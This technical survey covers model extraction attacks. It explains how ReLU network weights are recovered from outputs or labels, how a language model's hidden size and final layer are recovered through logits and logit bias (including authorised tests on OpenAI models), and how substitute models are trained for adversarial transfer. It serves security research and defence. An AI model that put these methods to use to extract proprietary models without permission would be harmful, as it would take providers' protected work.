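A neuron's bend runs along a line when there are two inputs, and along a 783-dimensional hyperplane when there are 784, the number of pixels in a small image. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1) and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. As an input crosses the bend, the slope changes by 6 in the direction of *x*₁ and by −3 in the direction of *x*₂. An attacker who mixes up the two sides gets −6 and 3 instead, but the ratio is still −2, so the weights are some multiple of (2, −1). The neuron's sum must be zero on the bend, which includes the point (0, 1), so if the weights are taken as (2, −1), the bias is 1. Later papers call a neuron's weights, known up to a multiple, its signature.

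A deep network is harder to solve for because bends from all its layers are mixed together. The attack by Carlini and colleagues searches along random lines for bends and treats each bend as coming from the first layer. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron then give proportional weights, while bends from deeper layers mostly give weights that match no others. The attacker keeps the weights that recur and works out their signs. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute its output for any input, treat that output as the input to a shallower network, and repeat the process. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so the attacker can find its weights, including their signs, by solving ordinary linear equations.

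The attacker can't freely set the values inside a hidden layer, so they make small random changes to the input, compute how the known layers respond, and solve a linear system for the next layer's weights. At each bend, about half of the preceding neurons are off on average. A neuron that is off outputs zero, so the weight on its output has no effect and stays unknown. One bend might yield (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and another (1, 2, ?, ?, 5). Doubling the second set makes the first two entries match, so the attacker can merge the sets into (2, 4, ?, 6, 10). To fill the remaining gap, the attacker follows the neuron's bend into regions where other neurons are on.

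### From gradients to outputs

In 1994, well before model stealing attacks, Charles Fefferman proved that the output of a network with sigmoid activations determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial equivalences. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) points out that his result assumes exact knowledge of the whole function, which no finite set of queries provides.

In work from 2018 and 2019 on models that explain their decisions, Milli and colleagues gave a method for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the service returns gradients, the slopes in all input directions at once, so a jump in the gradient directly exposes a neuron's signature. Jagielski and colleagues instead estimated slopes from differences between outputs, which made the attack practical against a service that returns only predictions. They call these networks two-layer because they count the output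 layer.

Rolnick and Kording extended the theory to deep networks in 2020, but their implementation recovered only the first two layers. Carlini and colleagues, working at about the same time, contributed ways to merge partial weights and keep numerical errors small. They compared their attack with both earlier attacks, Jagielski's in the first two rows of this table and Rolnick and Kording's in the next two. Each error is the largest difference in raw output.

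| Target | Queries, earlier attack | Largest error | Queries, 2020 attack | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, 32 neurons | 300,000 | 23 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 inputs, 128 neurons | 1.2 million | 34 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 inputs, layers of 10 and 10 | 4.2 million | 0.09 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 inputs, layers of 20 and 20 | 34 million | failed ten times | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
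| 80 inputs, layers of 40 and 20 | – | – | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 inputs, layers of 20, 10 and 10 | – | – | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The paper's claim of 100 times fewer queries applies only to the deeper networks. Against networks with one hidden layer, the 2020 attack used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as its predecessor but was more precise. Extracting the network with 128 hidden neurons, which has about 100,000 parameters, took less than an hour.

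The paper's title reflects a comparison with ciphers. A cipher passes a message through repeated rounds of linear and non-linear steps using a secret key, and cryptanalysts try to recover the key by comparing outputs for closely related inputs. A network has layers in place of rounds and weights in place of a key. Carlini and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if networks resisted this kind of attack, because cipher designers spend years making it fail, while network designers aim for accuracy.

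Their weak point was the sign problem. If each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, the attacker can find input changes that raise or lower the value of a single hidden neuron. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is on, which reveals the sign. For wider layers, the attacks had to try every combination of signs. The number of queries stayed modest, but the computing time doubled with each additional neuron in the layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ combinations.

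### Getting past the third layer

In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with two methods that run in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. One method solves a system of equations. A small change in the input changes each neuron's sum by an amount the attacker can calculate, up to sign, and changes the output by an amount the attacker can measure. The unknowns are the neurons' influences on the output. A neuron that is off has no influence, so solving the system reveals which neurons are off at that input and the correct sign for each one. The method needs at least as many independent directions of input change as there are neurons, which usually only the first layer allows. It would fail on the one-input example above, which has one direction and two neurons.

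The other method, the neuron wiggle, tests each neuron separately. On each side of the neuron's bend, the attacker makes a small input change chosen to alter the neuron's sum as much as possible. The output should change less on the side where the neuron is off, because the ReLU blocks the change there. Other neurons also respond to the input change, which makes the difference harder to detect, so the attack repeats the test at many bends and takes a vote.

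The group reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs. The neuron wiggle got all but ten of the signs right. But Liu and colleagues point out that the experiment took the signatures as given, so it tested only half of the attack. No one has recovered a network of that size from its outputs.

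The other half turned out to be the bottleneck. Foerster and colleagues, also in 2024, attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They recovered the first three layers, but after 36 hours on the fourth they had 6 of its 16 neurons. They also found that for many neurons the wiggle's vote stayed close no matter how many bends they added.

Liu and colleagues traced the failure at the fourth layer to two causes. The first is a shortage of equations. If three neurons are on in layer 2 but only two in layer 1, the values in layer 2 can vary in only two independent ways, which gives two equations for three weights. Each such bend leaves a range of possible answers, and the solution is to find the one that several bends of the same neuron share. In the fourth layer of one MNIST network, only about 6% of bends gave a unique answer alone, but combining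 bends made at least 90% of them usable.

The second cause is false matches, in which bends from deeper layers give consistent weights. This happens whenever two bends of a deeper neuron share the same pattern of on and off neurons in the layers between, because those layers then act as one fixed linear map. In 2020 Carlini and his co-authors had thought it exceedingly unlikely. To remove false matches, the attack predicts where a bend would run if it belonged to the current layer, then queries the target at 100 points along that path. If the real bend leaves the path, an unknown neuron must have turned it, so the bend comes from a deeper layer.

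To recover the signs, the attack combines the two methods of 2024. It takes the neurons whose signs the wiggle determined most clearly, removes them from the system of equations, and solves for the rest. Given the earlier layers and the signatures, the combined method recovered every sign on the 1.2-million-parameter design, while the wiggle alone got 15 wrong.

With these changes Liu and colleagues ran the whole attack from outputs alone, on a desktop processor.

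| Target | Queries | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, eight layers of 8 | 300 million | 1 h 47 min | relative error up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |
| CIFAR-10, eight layers of 8 | 930 million | 19 h 31 min | relative error up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ on 74% of inputs |
| MNIST, eight layers of 16 | – | – | stopped at layer 7 |

The attack recovered 99.7% of the MNIST network's effective weights, those that can influence the output, and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's. These percentages overstate the attack's success. In the smaller MNIST network, 6,272 of the 6,728 weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and missing a handful of weights in deeper layers is enough to leave a quarter of the inputs without a guarantee. The inputs are random points in a box from −1,000 to 1,000 in every direction, which look nothing like digits or photographs, so the percentages don't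 measure how well the copy would do on real images.

At Google's minimum price in 2016, 300 million queries would have cost $150,000. The recovered network is small enough to train on a laptop.

### Recovery from labels alone

With label-only access, an attacker can't measure slopes, but can still find points on the decision boundary by searching between two inputs with different labels. In a ReLU network, the boundary also consists of flat pieces joined at bends. Suppose a classifier with two inputs outputs "yes" when *x*₂ is greater than ReLU(*x*₁ − 1). Its boundary is level until *x*₁ = 1 and then climbs at 45 degrees. The bend at (1, 0) lies on the line *x*₁ = 1, where the neuron switches on. One bend gives a point on that line but not the line's direction, so the attacker has to find other points where the decision boundary crosses the same neuron's line.

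Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024. It needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, again because of the signs. In the same year, Carlini, Shamir and co-authors proposed a polynomial-time attack, which they presented at Eurocrypt 2025. To find a neuron's sign, they start at one of its bends and walk along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The switch tends to happen sooner on the side where the first neuron is on, because its changes reach the later layers. This tendency is weak, so the method combines results from 100 to 1,000 bends.

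Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, explain why this was still some way from an attack on a real service. When Carlini, Shamir and co-authors tested the walking step on trained networks, they had access to the networks' internal states. Their later demonstration used only labels, but on a network whose weights they had constructed by hand.

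Ito and his co-authors get the sign from information the attacker already has. Each bend in the decision boundary separates two flat pieces, and each piece has its own perpendicular direction. In the example, the level piece's perpendicular is (0, 1) and the sloping piece's is (−1, 1). The neuron's weights, (1, 0), are at a right angle to the first but not the second, so the neuron is on at the sloping piece. In a larger network, other neurons also tilt the boundary, so neither angle is exactly 90 degrees. But the neuron's own weights make the angle vary more on the side where it is on, and about 50 bends are enough to see the difference.

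On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5, and a further check corrected the other four. The walking method found 337 from the same bends. Both methods started from error-free signatures and earlier layers.

Using only labels, the complete attack recovered networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST and on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. It used 400,000 bends for each six-layer network and missed only neurons that are always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, and 98% agreement is easier to reach if a network assigns most noise to a few classes. Even so, the attack reached about the same depth as the attack on raw outputs did at the same width, with far less information from each query.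 The copy can match only the target's labels, because multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves every label unchanged.

It is less clear that these attacks stay polynomial in practice. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims exact sign recovery in polynomial time under label-only access. But every method of this kind depends on finding enough bends for each neuron. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines how the number found varies with how often a neuron switches. A neuron that almost never switches could require a very long search, even if the calculation that follows is fast.

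### What the attacks still assume

Numerical precision limits all of these attacks. Estimating a slope means subtracting two nearly equal outputs, which leaves an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues found that the error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, enough to make the third unrecoverable. They used the rough copy to predict where a neuron's bends should be, found the true bends nearby with a short search, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Liu and colleagues still name rounding error as the main obstacle to deeper end-to-end attacks.

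The attacks on numerical outputs assume that the service calculates with 64-bit numbers and returns unrounded raw scores. If a service rounds to five decimal places, as BigML did in 2016, a slope estimated from two queries 0.001 apart can be wrong by 0.01. In 2020 Carlini and his co-authors expected that adding noise or returning only labels would easily defeat their attack. Recovery from labels alone has since proved possible for small networks, but with a different method.

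Most of the attacks also require knowledge of the architecture. An attacker who knows that a layer has 16 neurons can keep the 16 largest groups of matching bends and discard the rest as noise from deeper layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to remove this requirement, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) also tries to do so for convolutional networks. These networks are common in image recognition and apply the same small filter across the whole image. The main experiments described above used fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

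In 2020, Carlini and his co-authors considered only one of their assumptions fundamental, that the network is piecewise linear. Their attack searches for bends, and a smooth activation such as the sigmoid has none. Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero, still has a bend, and *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) adapts the slope calculations to it. But some stages of that attack use gradients, hidden values and the true weights of earlier layers, which an ordinary customer could not see, so the paper calls its experiments "assisted extraction".

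### Networks that take exponentially many queries

As mentioned earlier, Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks take exponentially many queries to extract. Their proof concerns networks of width 3*k* and depth 2, which take on the order of *p*^*k* queries even if the service returns logits. Here *p* is the number of values each input can take, which is 256 for an ordinary image pixel.

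Such a network can work like a combination lock. Three ReLUs are enough to build a spike that is positive at one value of one input and zero at all the others:

ReLU(*x* − *c* + *s*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − *c*) + ReLU(*x* − *c* − *s*)

Here *c* is the secret value and *s* is the gap between neighbouring values. A network with one such spike for each of *k* inputs uses 3*k* neurons in its first layer. One neuron in the next layer adds up the spikes and has a threshold so high that it switches on only if all *k* are present. The output is therefore zero everywhere except at one combination, which the attacker can only guess. With nine first-layer neurons there are 16.8 million combinations, and with 30 about 10²⁴.

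The theorem rules out an attack that is efficient on every network. Any claim of efficient extraction must therefore exclude cases like this one, as Jagielski and his co-authors acknowledge for their own attack. The theorem doesn't show how hard trained networks are to extract. The lock is hard because its output is constant almost everywhere, so a search along random lines finds nothing. A network that classifies images has to respond to differences between its inputs, and in the experiments random lines crossed the bends of most of its neurons. The lock is also hard only for an attacker who needs a functionally equivalent copy. A copy that always returned zero would agree with the nine-neuron version on all but one of its 16.8 million inputs.

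Trained networks contain milder versions of the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe some weights as unreachable. Such a weight connects two neurons that are both on for some inputs, but the earlier neuron is off everywhere along the later one's bend, so measurements at the bend never reveal the weight. Other weights are rare, and the attacker can find them by collecting more bends. In tests that took the earlier layers as given, doubling the number of bends raised the share of inputs unaffected by missing weights from 71% to 80% on the network with layers of 16, which had no unreachable weights. On the MNIST network with layers of 8, which had eight unreachable weights, the share rose from 74.1% to 74.8%. Ito and colleagues recover unreachable weights from the bends of neurons one layer further on.

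## What can be solved for in a large language model?

The attacks on ReLU networks, which work inwards from the input, don't carry over to large language models. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. Language models also contain components that those attacks can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network the attacks have recovered.

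In March 2024, two papers showed that an attacker can start from a language model's output, because the model's last step is linear. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) aims to recover the last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) concentrates on what customers could learn about a provider's model and its updates.

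### Many logits from a few numbers

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the hidden size. The model then multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary to get the logits. The smallest version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

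The consequences are easier to see with a vocabulary of five and a hidden size of two.

| Token | Weights | Response 1, hidden vector (1, 1) | Response 2, hidden vector (1, −1) | Response 3, hidden vector (1.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| D | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | −1.2 |
| E | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 1.8 |

The third response is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. An attacker can work this out without seeing the weights or the hidden vectors. If the multipliers are *a* and *b*, token A gives 3*a* + *b* = 3 and token B gives 2*b* = 1.2, so *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.8. The same multipliers give the correct logits for C, D and E. Each response is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points this model can produce lie in one plane, which the first two responses determine.

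Services that return token scores give log-probabilities rather than logits. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant shared by every token in that response. Subtracting the average log-probability in each response removes this constant, and the resulting vectors still lie in a space with no more dimensions than the hidden size.

### Counting the dimensions

The rank of a collection of responses is the number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. In the example, the rank is 1 after one response and 2 after two, and it stays at 2 however many more the attacker collects. With a real model, the attacker collects responses until the rank stops rising, at which point it equals the hidden size. The attacker needs the logits of only slightly more tokens than the hidden size, not of the whole vocabulary.

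Rounding complicates the count because it makes every response slightly independent of the others. Both groups therefore computed singular values, which measure how far the responses extend in each independent direction. The values are large for real directions and tiny for those caused by rounding, so the attacker finds the count by looking for the sharpest drop in the values.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models with hidden sizes from 768 to 8,192. Five of the estimates were exact or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768 but was estimated at 757. Its hidden vectors use only 757 directions at the usual numerical precision, so the attack had measured the effective size correctly. A provider could also falsify the measurement. The same researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 by adding extra weights and random noise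 to its final layer.

Once the attacker knows the subspace, recovering a complete set of logits takes far fewer queries, just as two logits were enough to predict the other three in the example. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the number of queries falls from about 20,000 to 800.

The subspace also identifies the model. Finlayson and his co-authors compared saved versions of a small open model from different points in its training, and an output from one version didn't fit the subspaces of the versions before and after it. A customer could use this to monitor a provider for changes. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new subspace suggests the provider has retrained all of it.

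### The last layer, up to a transformation

The calculation that gives the singular values also gives a matrix that spans the same subspace as the model's final weights, but it isn't the same matrix, because different weights can produce the same logits. In the example, suppose the attacker replaces each token's first weight with the sum of its two weights, and replaces the second hidden number with the second minus the first. Token A's weights become (3, 1) and the third hidden vector becomes (1.4, −1.2). The logit is 3 × 1.4 − 1.2 = 3.0, as before. Any invertible mixing of the columns leaves the logits unchanged if the hidden vectors are adjusted to match, so with a hidden size of 1,024, about a million numbers remain undetermined.

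More queries can't remove all of this ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues prove that for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting the earlier layers to match gives a model with different final weights but identical outputs. Reordering the neurons in a ReLU network likewise leaves its outputs unchanged.

In principle, an attacker can get closer to the real matrix, because most language models rescale each hidden vector to nearly the same length just before the final layer. The three hidden vectors in the example all have length √2, so they lie on a circle, which the final weight matrix stretches into an ellipse. Fitting the ellipse reveals how much the matrix stretches each direction, leaving only a rotation unknown. A rotation has about half as many free numbers as a general mixing.

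In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) accurately recovered the ellipse on which a model's outputs lie, using a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They consider the method infeasible for production models and propose using the ellipse as a signature that outsiders can't forge.

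Another idea is to exploit the fact that providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Few transformations would turn the recovered matrix into one with only allowed values, so the right one might be identifiable. Carlini and his co-authors raise this possibility but note that the search is NP-hard in general.

### The tests on OpenAI's models

In early 2024 no major service returned complete sets of logits. Some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and offered logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block a word. A customer could raise an unlikely token's logit until the token appeared among those returned, then correct for the known bias. Repeating this for other tokens recovered the missing logits.

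OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

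OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers write that the full-layer attack also worked on all five models, but their results list it as not carried out on the last three, to protect the weights. This leaves ada and babbage as the only documented extractions. The typical error in a recovered weight was less than 10⁻³, after the researchers had used the real matrix to find the best-fitting transformation. An attacker wouldn't have that matrix and so couldn't do this step.

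The responses from ada and babbage also showed that both models used LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average from each hidden vector before rescaling it, while RMSNorm only rescales. With LayerNorm, subtracting the average response from all the responses lowers their rank by one, and this happened for both models.

Working without OpenAI's help, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 responses from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses could have raised the count. From this they inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models of that width.

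Both steps are weak. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 (3 × 512), which is a multiple of 512 but not a power of two. Another such multiple, 4,608 (9 × 512), falls inside the measured range. OpenAI has not published a figure that would settle this.

### What interfaces still reveal

After Carlini and his co-authors disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same query. Hiding only the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack, because the amount of bias needed to make a token the most likely one also reveals its logit. Removing logit bias would have stopped both groups' methods, but customers would have lost a useful feature.

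Accounts differ on what access providers still offer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) says that OpenAI's interface still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, and Finlayson and colleagues reported in October 2025 that customers could still find the log-probability of any token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers have removed logit bias and now return only the log-probability of each generated token. Either OpenAI tightened its interface between these reports or the restriction is less general than Ellis, Wang and colleagues suggest. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, still list log-probabilities as an optional output of such services.

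An attacker can learn something about the hidden size even through the narrow interface that Ellis and colleagues describe. Their attack, NightVision, uses prompts for which the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. It sends each prompt many times to collect different tokens, each with its log-probability. The attacker then keeps only the tokens that appeared under every prompt, which gives a complete table of log-probabilities, and estimates the table's rank as before.

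NightVision estimates the model's depth and number of parameters from the estimated hidden size and the time the service takes to return its first token. The model has to process the whole prompt before it answers, which takes longer in a deeper or wider model.

On 32 open models, the estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. The method rounds its estimate to a multiple of 128, which helps produce exact matches. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, assuming an accurate hidden size.

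NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, because the attacker must wait for the same tokens to appear under every prompt. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000. In 2024, Carlini et al. paid $200 to find the exact hidden size of a GPT-3.5 model. The restrictions have made the leak far more expensive to exploit and the results much less precise, but they haven't stopped it.

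### The rest of the model

The last layer contains a small share of a language model's parameters. In the smallest LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the model's 7 billion parameters. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. The layer is also of little use alone, because it only converts hidden vectors into logits, and the attacker doesn't have the layers that compute those vectors.

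Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because the layers before the last one are non-linear. No published query attack has since recovered those layers from a production language model. Ellis and colleagues compared attacks on such models in 2026, and the properties they listed were hidden size, depth and number of parameters. A competitor who wants a model's abilities has to train a copy on that model's answers instead.

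Researchers have separately studied whether a learner could reproduce a language model's behaviour with a mathematical guarantee, without recovering its weights. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) assumes that the learner can make "conditional queries", in which it chooses any opening text and receives a random continuation from the model, without log-probabilities.

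Their second assumption is that the model has low rank, in a broader sense than before. This rank is defined using a table with a column for every possible opening of a given length and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. A model has rank *S* if the table's rank never exceeds *S*, whatever the length of the opening. Hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model, have this property. They move at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emit a token at each step. If there are two states, the probabilities after any opening are a weighted average of the two states' probabilities, so the rank is at most 2.

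Liu and Moitra prove that a learner can copy any such model with a number of queries and computing time that grow polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size, text length and required accuracy. The copy generates text with probabilities close to the target's in total variation distance. For each length, the learner finds a few representative openings whose continuations can be combined to describe those of any other opening. It then learns how the combination changes when one more token is added. Small errors in these combinations could grow exponentially over a long text, so the procedure corrects its probabilities after every token.

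The theorem doesn't cover real transformers, even though their hidden size is small. A small hidden size limits the rank of the next-token logits, but the theorem requires the probabilities of entire continuations to have low rank.

Later work narrows this gap. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables from the logits of many modern models over varying prompts and responses, and found that these tables have approximately low rank. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning models with this property. But this algorithm queries logits, which providers have been restricting since 2024, whereas Liu and Moitra's needs only text.

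## How is a substitute model trained?

An attacker who can't solve for a target model's parameters can instead train a new model on the target's outputs. This works on image classifiers with millions of parameters, far larger than the networks whose weights researchers have recovered, and the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. But the copy may not match the target on inputs outside the copy's training data.

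Most attacks follow the same steps:

1. Choose a first batch of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record its outputs.
3. Train a new model to give the same outputs for those inputs.
4. Choose further inputs, often with the help of the half-trained copy, and query the target again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out.

Some attacks choose all their inputs at the start and skip step 4. Step 3 is ordinary training, so the attacks differ mainly in where the inputs come from.

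### What one answer teaches

Write *f*ᵢ(*x*) for the probability the target gives to class *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) for the copy's. If the service returns probabilities, a common loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

*L*(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ln(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*g*ᵢ(*x*))

If the service returns only a label *y*, the attacker treats it as a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The formula then shrinks to

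*L*(*x*) = −ln *g*_y(*x*)

The photograph from the first section shows what the second formula misses. Suppose two half-trained copies give these probabilities.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Rabbit | Loss, probabilities | Loss, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | – | – |
| First copy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.357 |
| Second copy | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.783 | 0.357 |

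The second copy assigns some probability to rabbit, whereas the target assigns it to dog. The target's probabilities reveal this mistake, but the label "cat" gives both copies the same loss. Training on the label also pushes the copy's probability for cat towards 1, although the target's is well below 1. An attacker who sees only labels can still discover that this cat looks like a dog, but only by sending similar photographs until the label changes.

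### Synthetic inputs near the decision boundary

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a substitute model they could use to compute adversarial examples. They assumed that the attacker sees only the labels the target model returns and has almost no data. They first queried the target with random noise, but their substitutes learned nothing from it, so they started with a few realistic images and altered those.

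The method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, makes one new input from each existing one. The attacker trains a substitute on the images labelled so far, then works out how its score for the target's label *y* changes with each pixel. These slopes come from the attacker's own model, so they cost no queries. The new image is

*x*′ = *x* + λ · sgn(∂*g*_y/∂*x*)

where sgn keeps only the sign of each slope and λ is a small step. Take an image of two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.2. If the slopes are 0.8 and −0.3 and λ is 0.1, the new image is (0.6, 0.1). The attacker asks the target to label it, retrains the substitute, and repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

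The researchers chose these directions because the model's output changes quickly along them, and they wanted the substitute to learn the target's decision boundary. With a positive λ, however, the formula raises the score for the current label, which tends to move the image further inside its class. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) describes the method using the slope of the loss instead of the score, which has the opposite sign and leads towards the boundary. Papernot and his co-authors found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds improved the substitute. They suggested that repeated steps in one direction had pushed pixels outside their allowed range.

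The researchers' main target was a handwritten-digit classifier at MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They uploaded 50,000 training images, and MetaMind trained a model with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its architecture. The attack needed only a rough idea of the task, a suitable type of network and some starting images.

| Starting images | Queries | Substitute's accuracy | Adversarial examples that fooled MetaMind |
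|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from the public test set | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The second substitute misclassified a third of the digits but was nearly as useful for the attack. To make an adversarial example, the attacker shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the substitute's loss. The example transfers if the same shift also moves the image across the target's decision boundary. The substitute therefore has to give the right direction for the shift near that image, even if its own boundary is in the wrong place.

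Suppose the target is the linear classifier used earlier, with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, and the substitute has the same weights but a bias of −1.5. The substitute mislabels every input between the two parallel boundaries, so its accuracy could be poor. At (2, 0) the target's score is 4.5 and the substitute's is 2.5. Lowering the first feature and raising the second by the same amount ε reduces both scores by 3ε. A shift of 1 changes only the substitute's label, but a shift of 1.6 changes both labels.

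Papernot and colleagues report no strong correlation between a substitute's accuracy and how well its adversarial examples transfer. Their evidence is three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier, where the least accurate, at 60.12%, did about as well as two at 71.42% or better. But in their own results for nine substitute architectures on handwritten digits, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of about 0.9. Removing the convolutional layers caused the largest drop in transfer, and may have harmed both the substitute's accuracy and the orientation of its decision boundary. An attacker can therefore use a substitute with mediocre accuracy, though a more accurate one usually transferred better.

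The researchers also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, starting from 100 images. To save queries, they stopped doubling the training set after a few rounds and altered only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each later round. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
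|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with alternating steps and random selection | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which explains why such a simple substitute worked so well after 800 queries. Amazon also returned probabilities, but the researchers ignored them to keep to their label-only rule. An attacker who used them could have solved for the model's parameters.

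This method is much less useful to a thief. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, notes that copies made this way are much less accurate than other copies, because the method aims to approximate the target's decision boundary, not to match its performance on the task. All the synthetic images are also variations on the same few originals.

### Photographs from public collections

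A thief can send real photographs instead, even if they have little to do with the target's task. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) used 3,420,662 images from two public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO. They discarded the original labels, had the target label every image, and trained a copy on the newly labeled images. A facial expression classifier that can only output emotions will label a photograph of a bridge "happy" or "sad", and even such meaningless labels carry information about how the classifier divides up images.

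The researchers tested this on three target models that returned only labels. They compared the copies with a model trained on a smaller set of relevant images and their correct labels, which an attacker could build without querying the target. They also had the target relabel those images. The figures are accuracies averaged over the classes.

| Task | Target | Unrelated images, target's labels | Relevant images, correct labels | Relevant images, target's labels | Both sets, target's labels |
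|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions, 7 classes | 88.7% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Objects, 9 classes | 95.3% | 94.0% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
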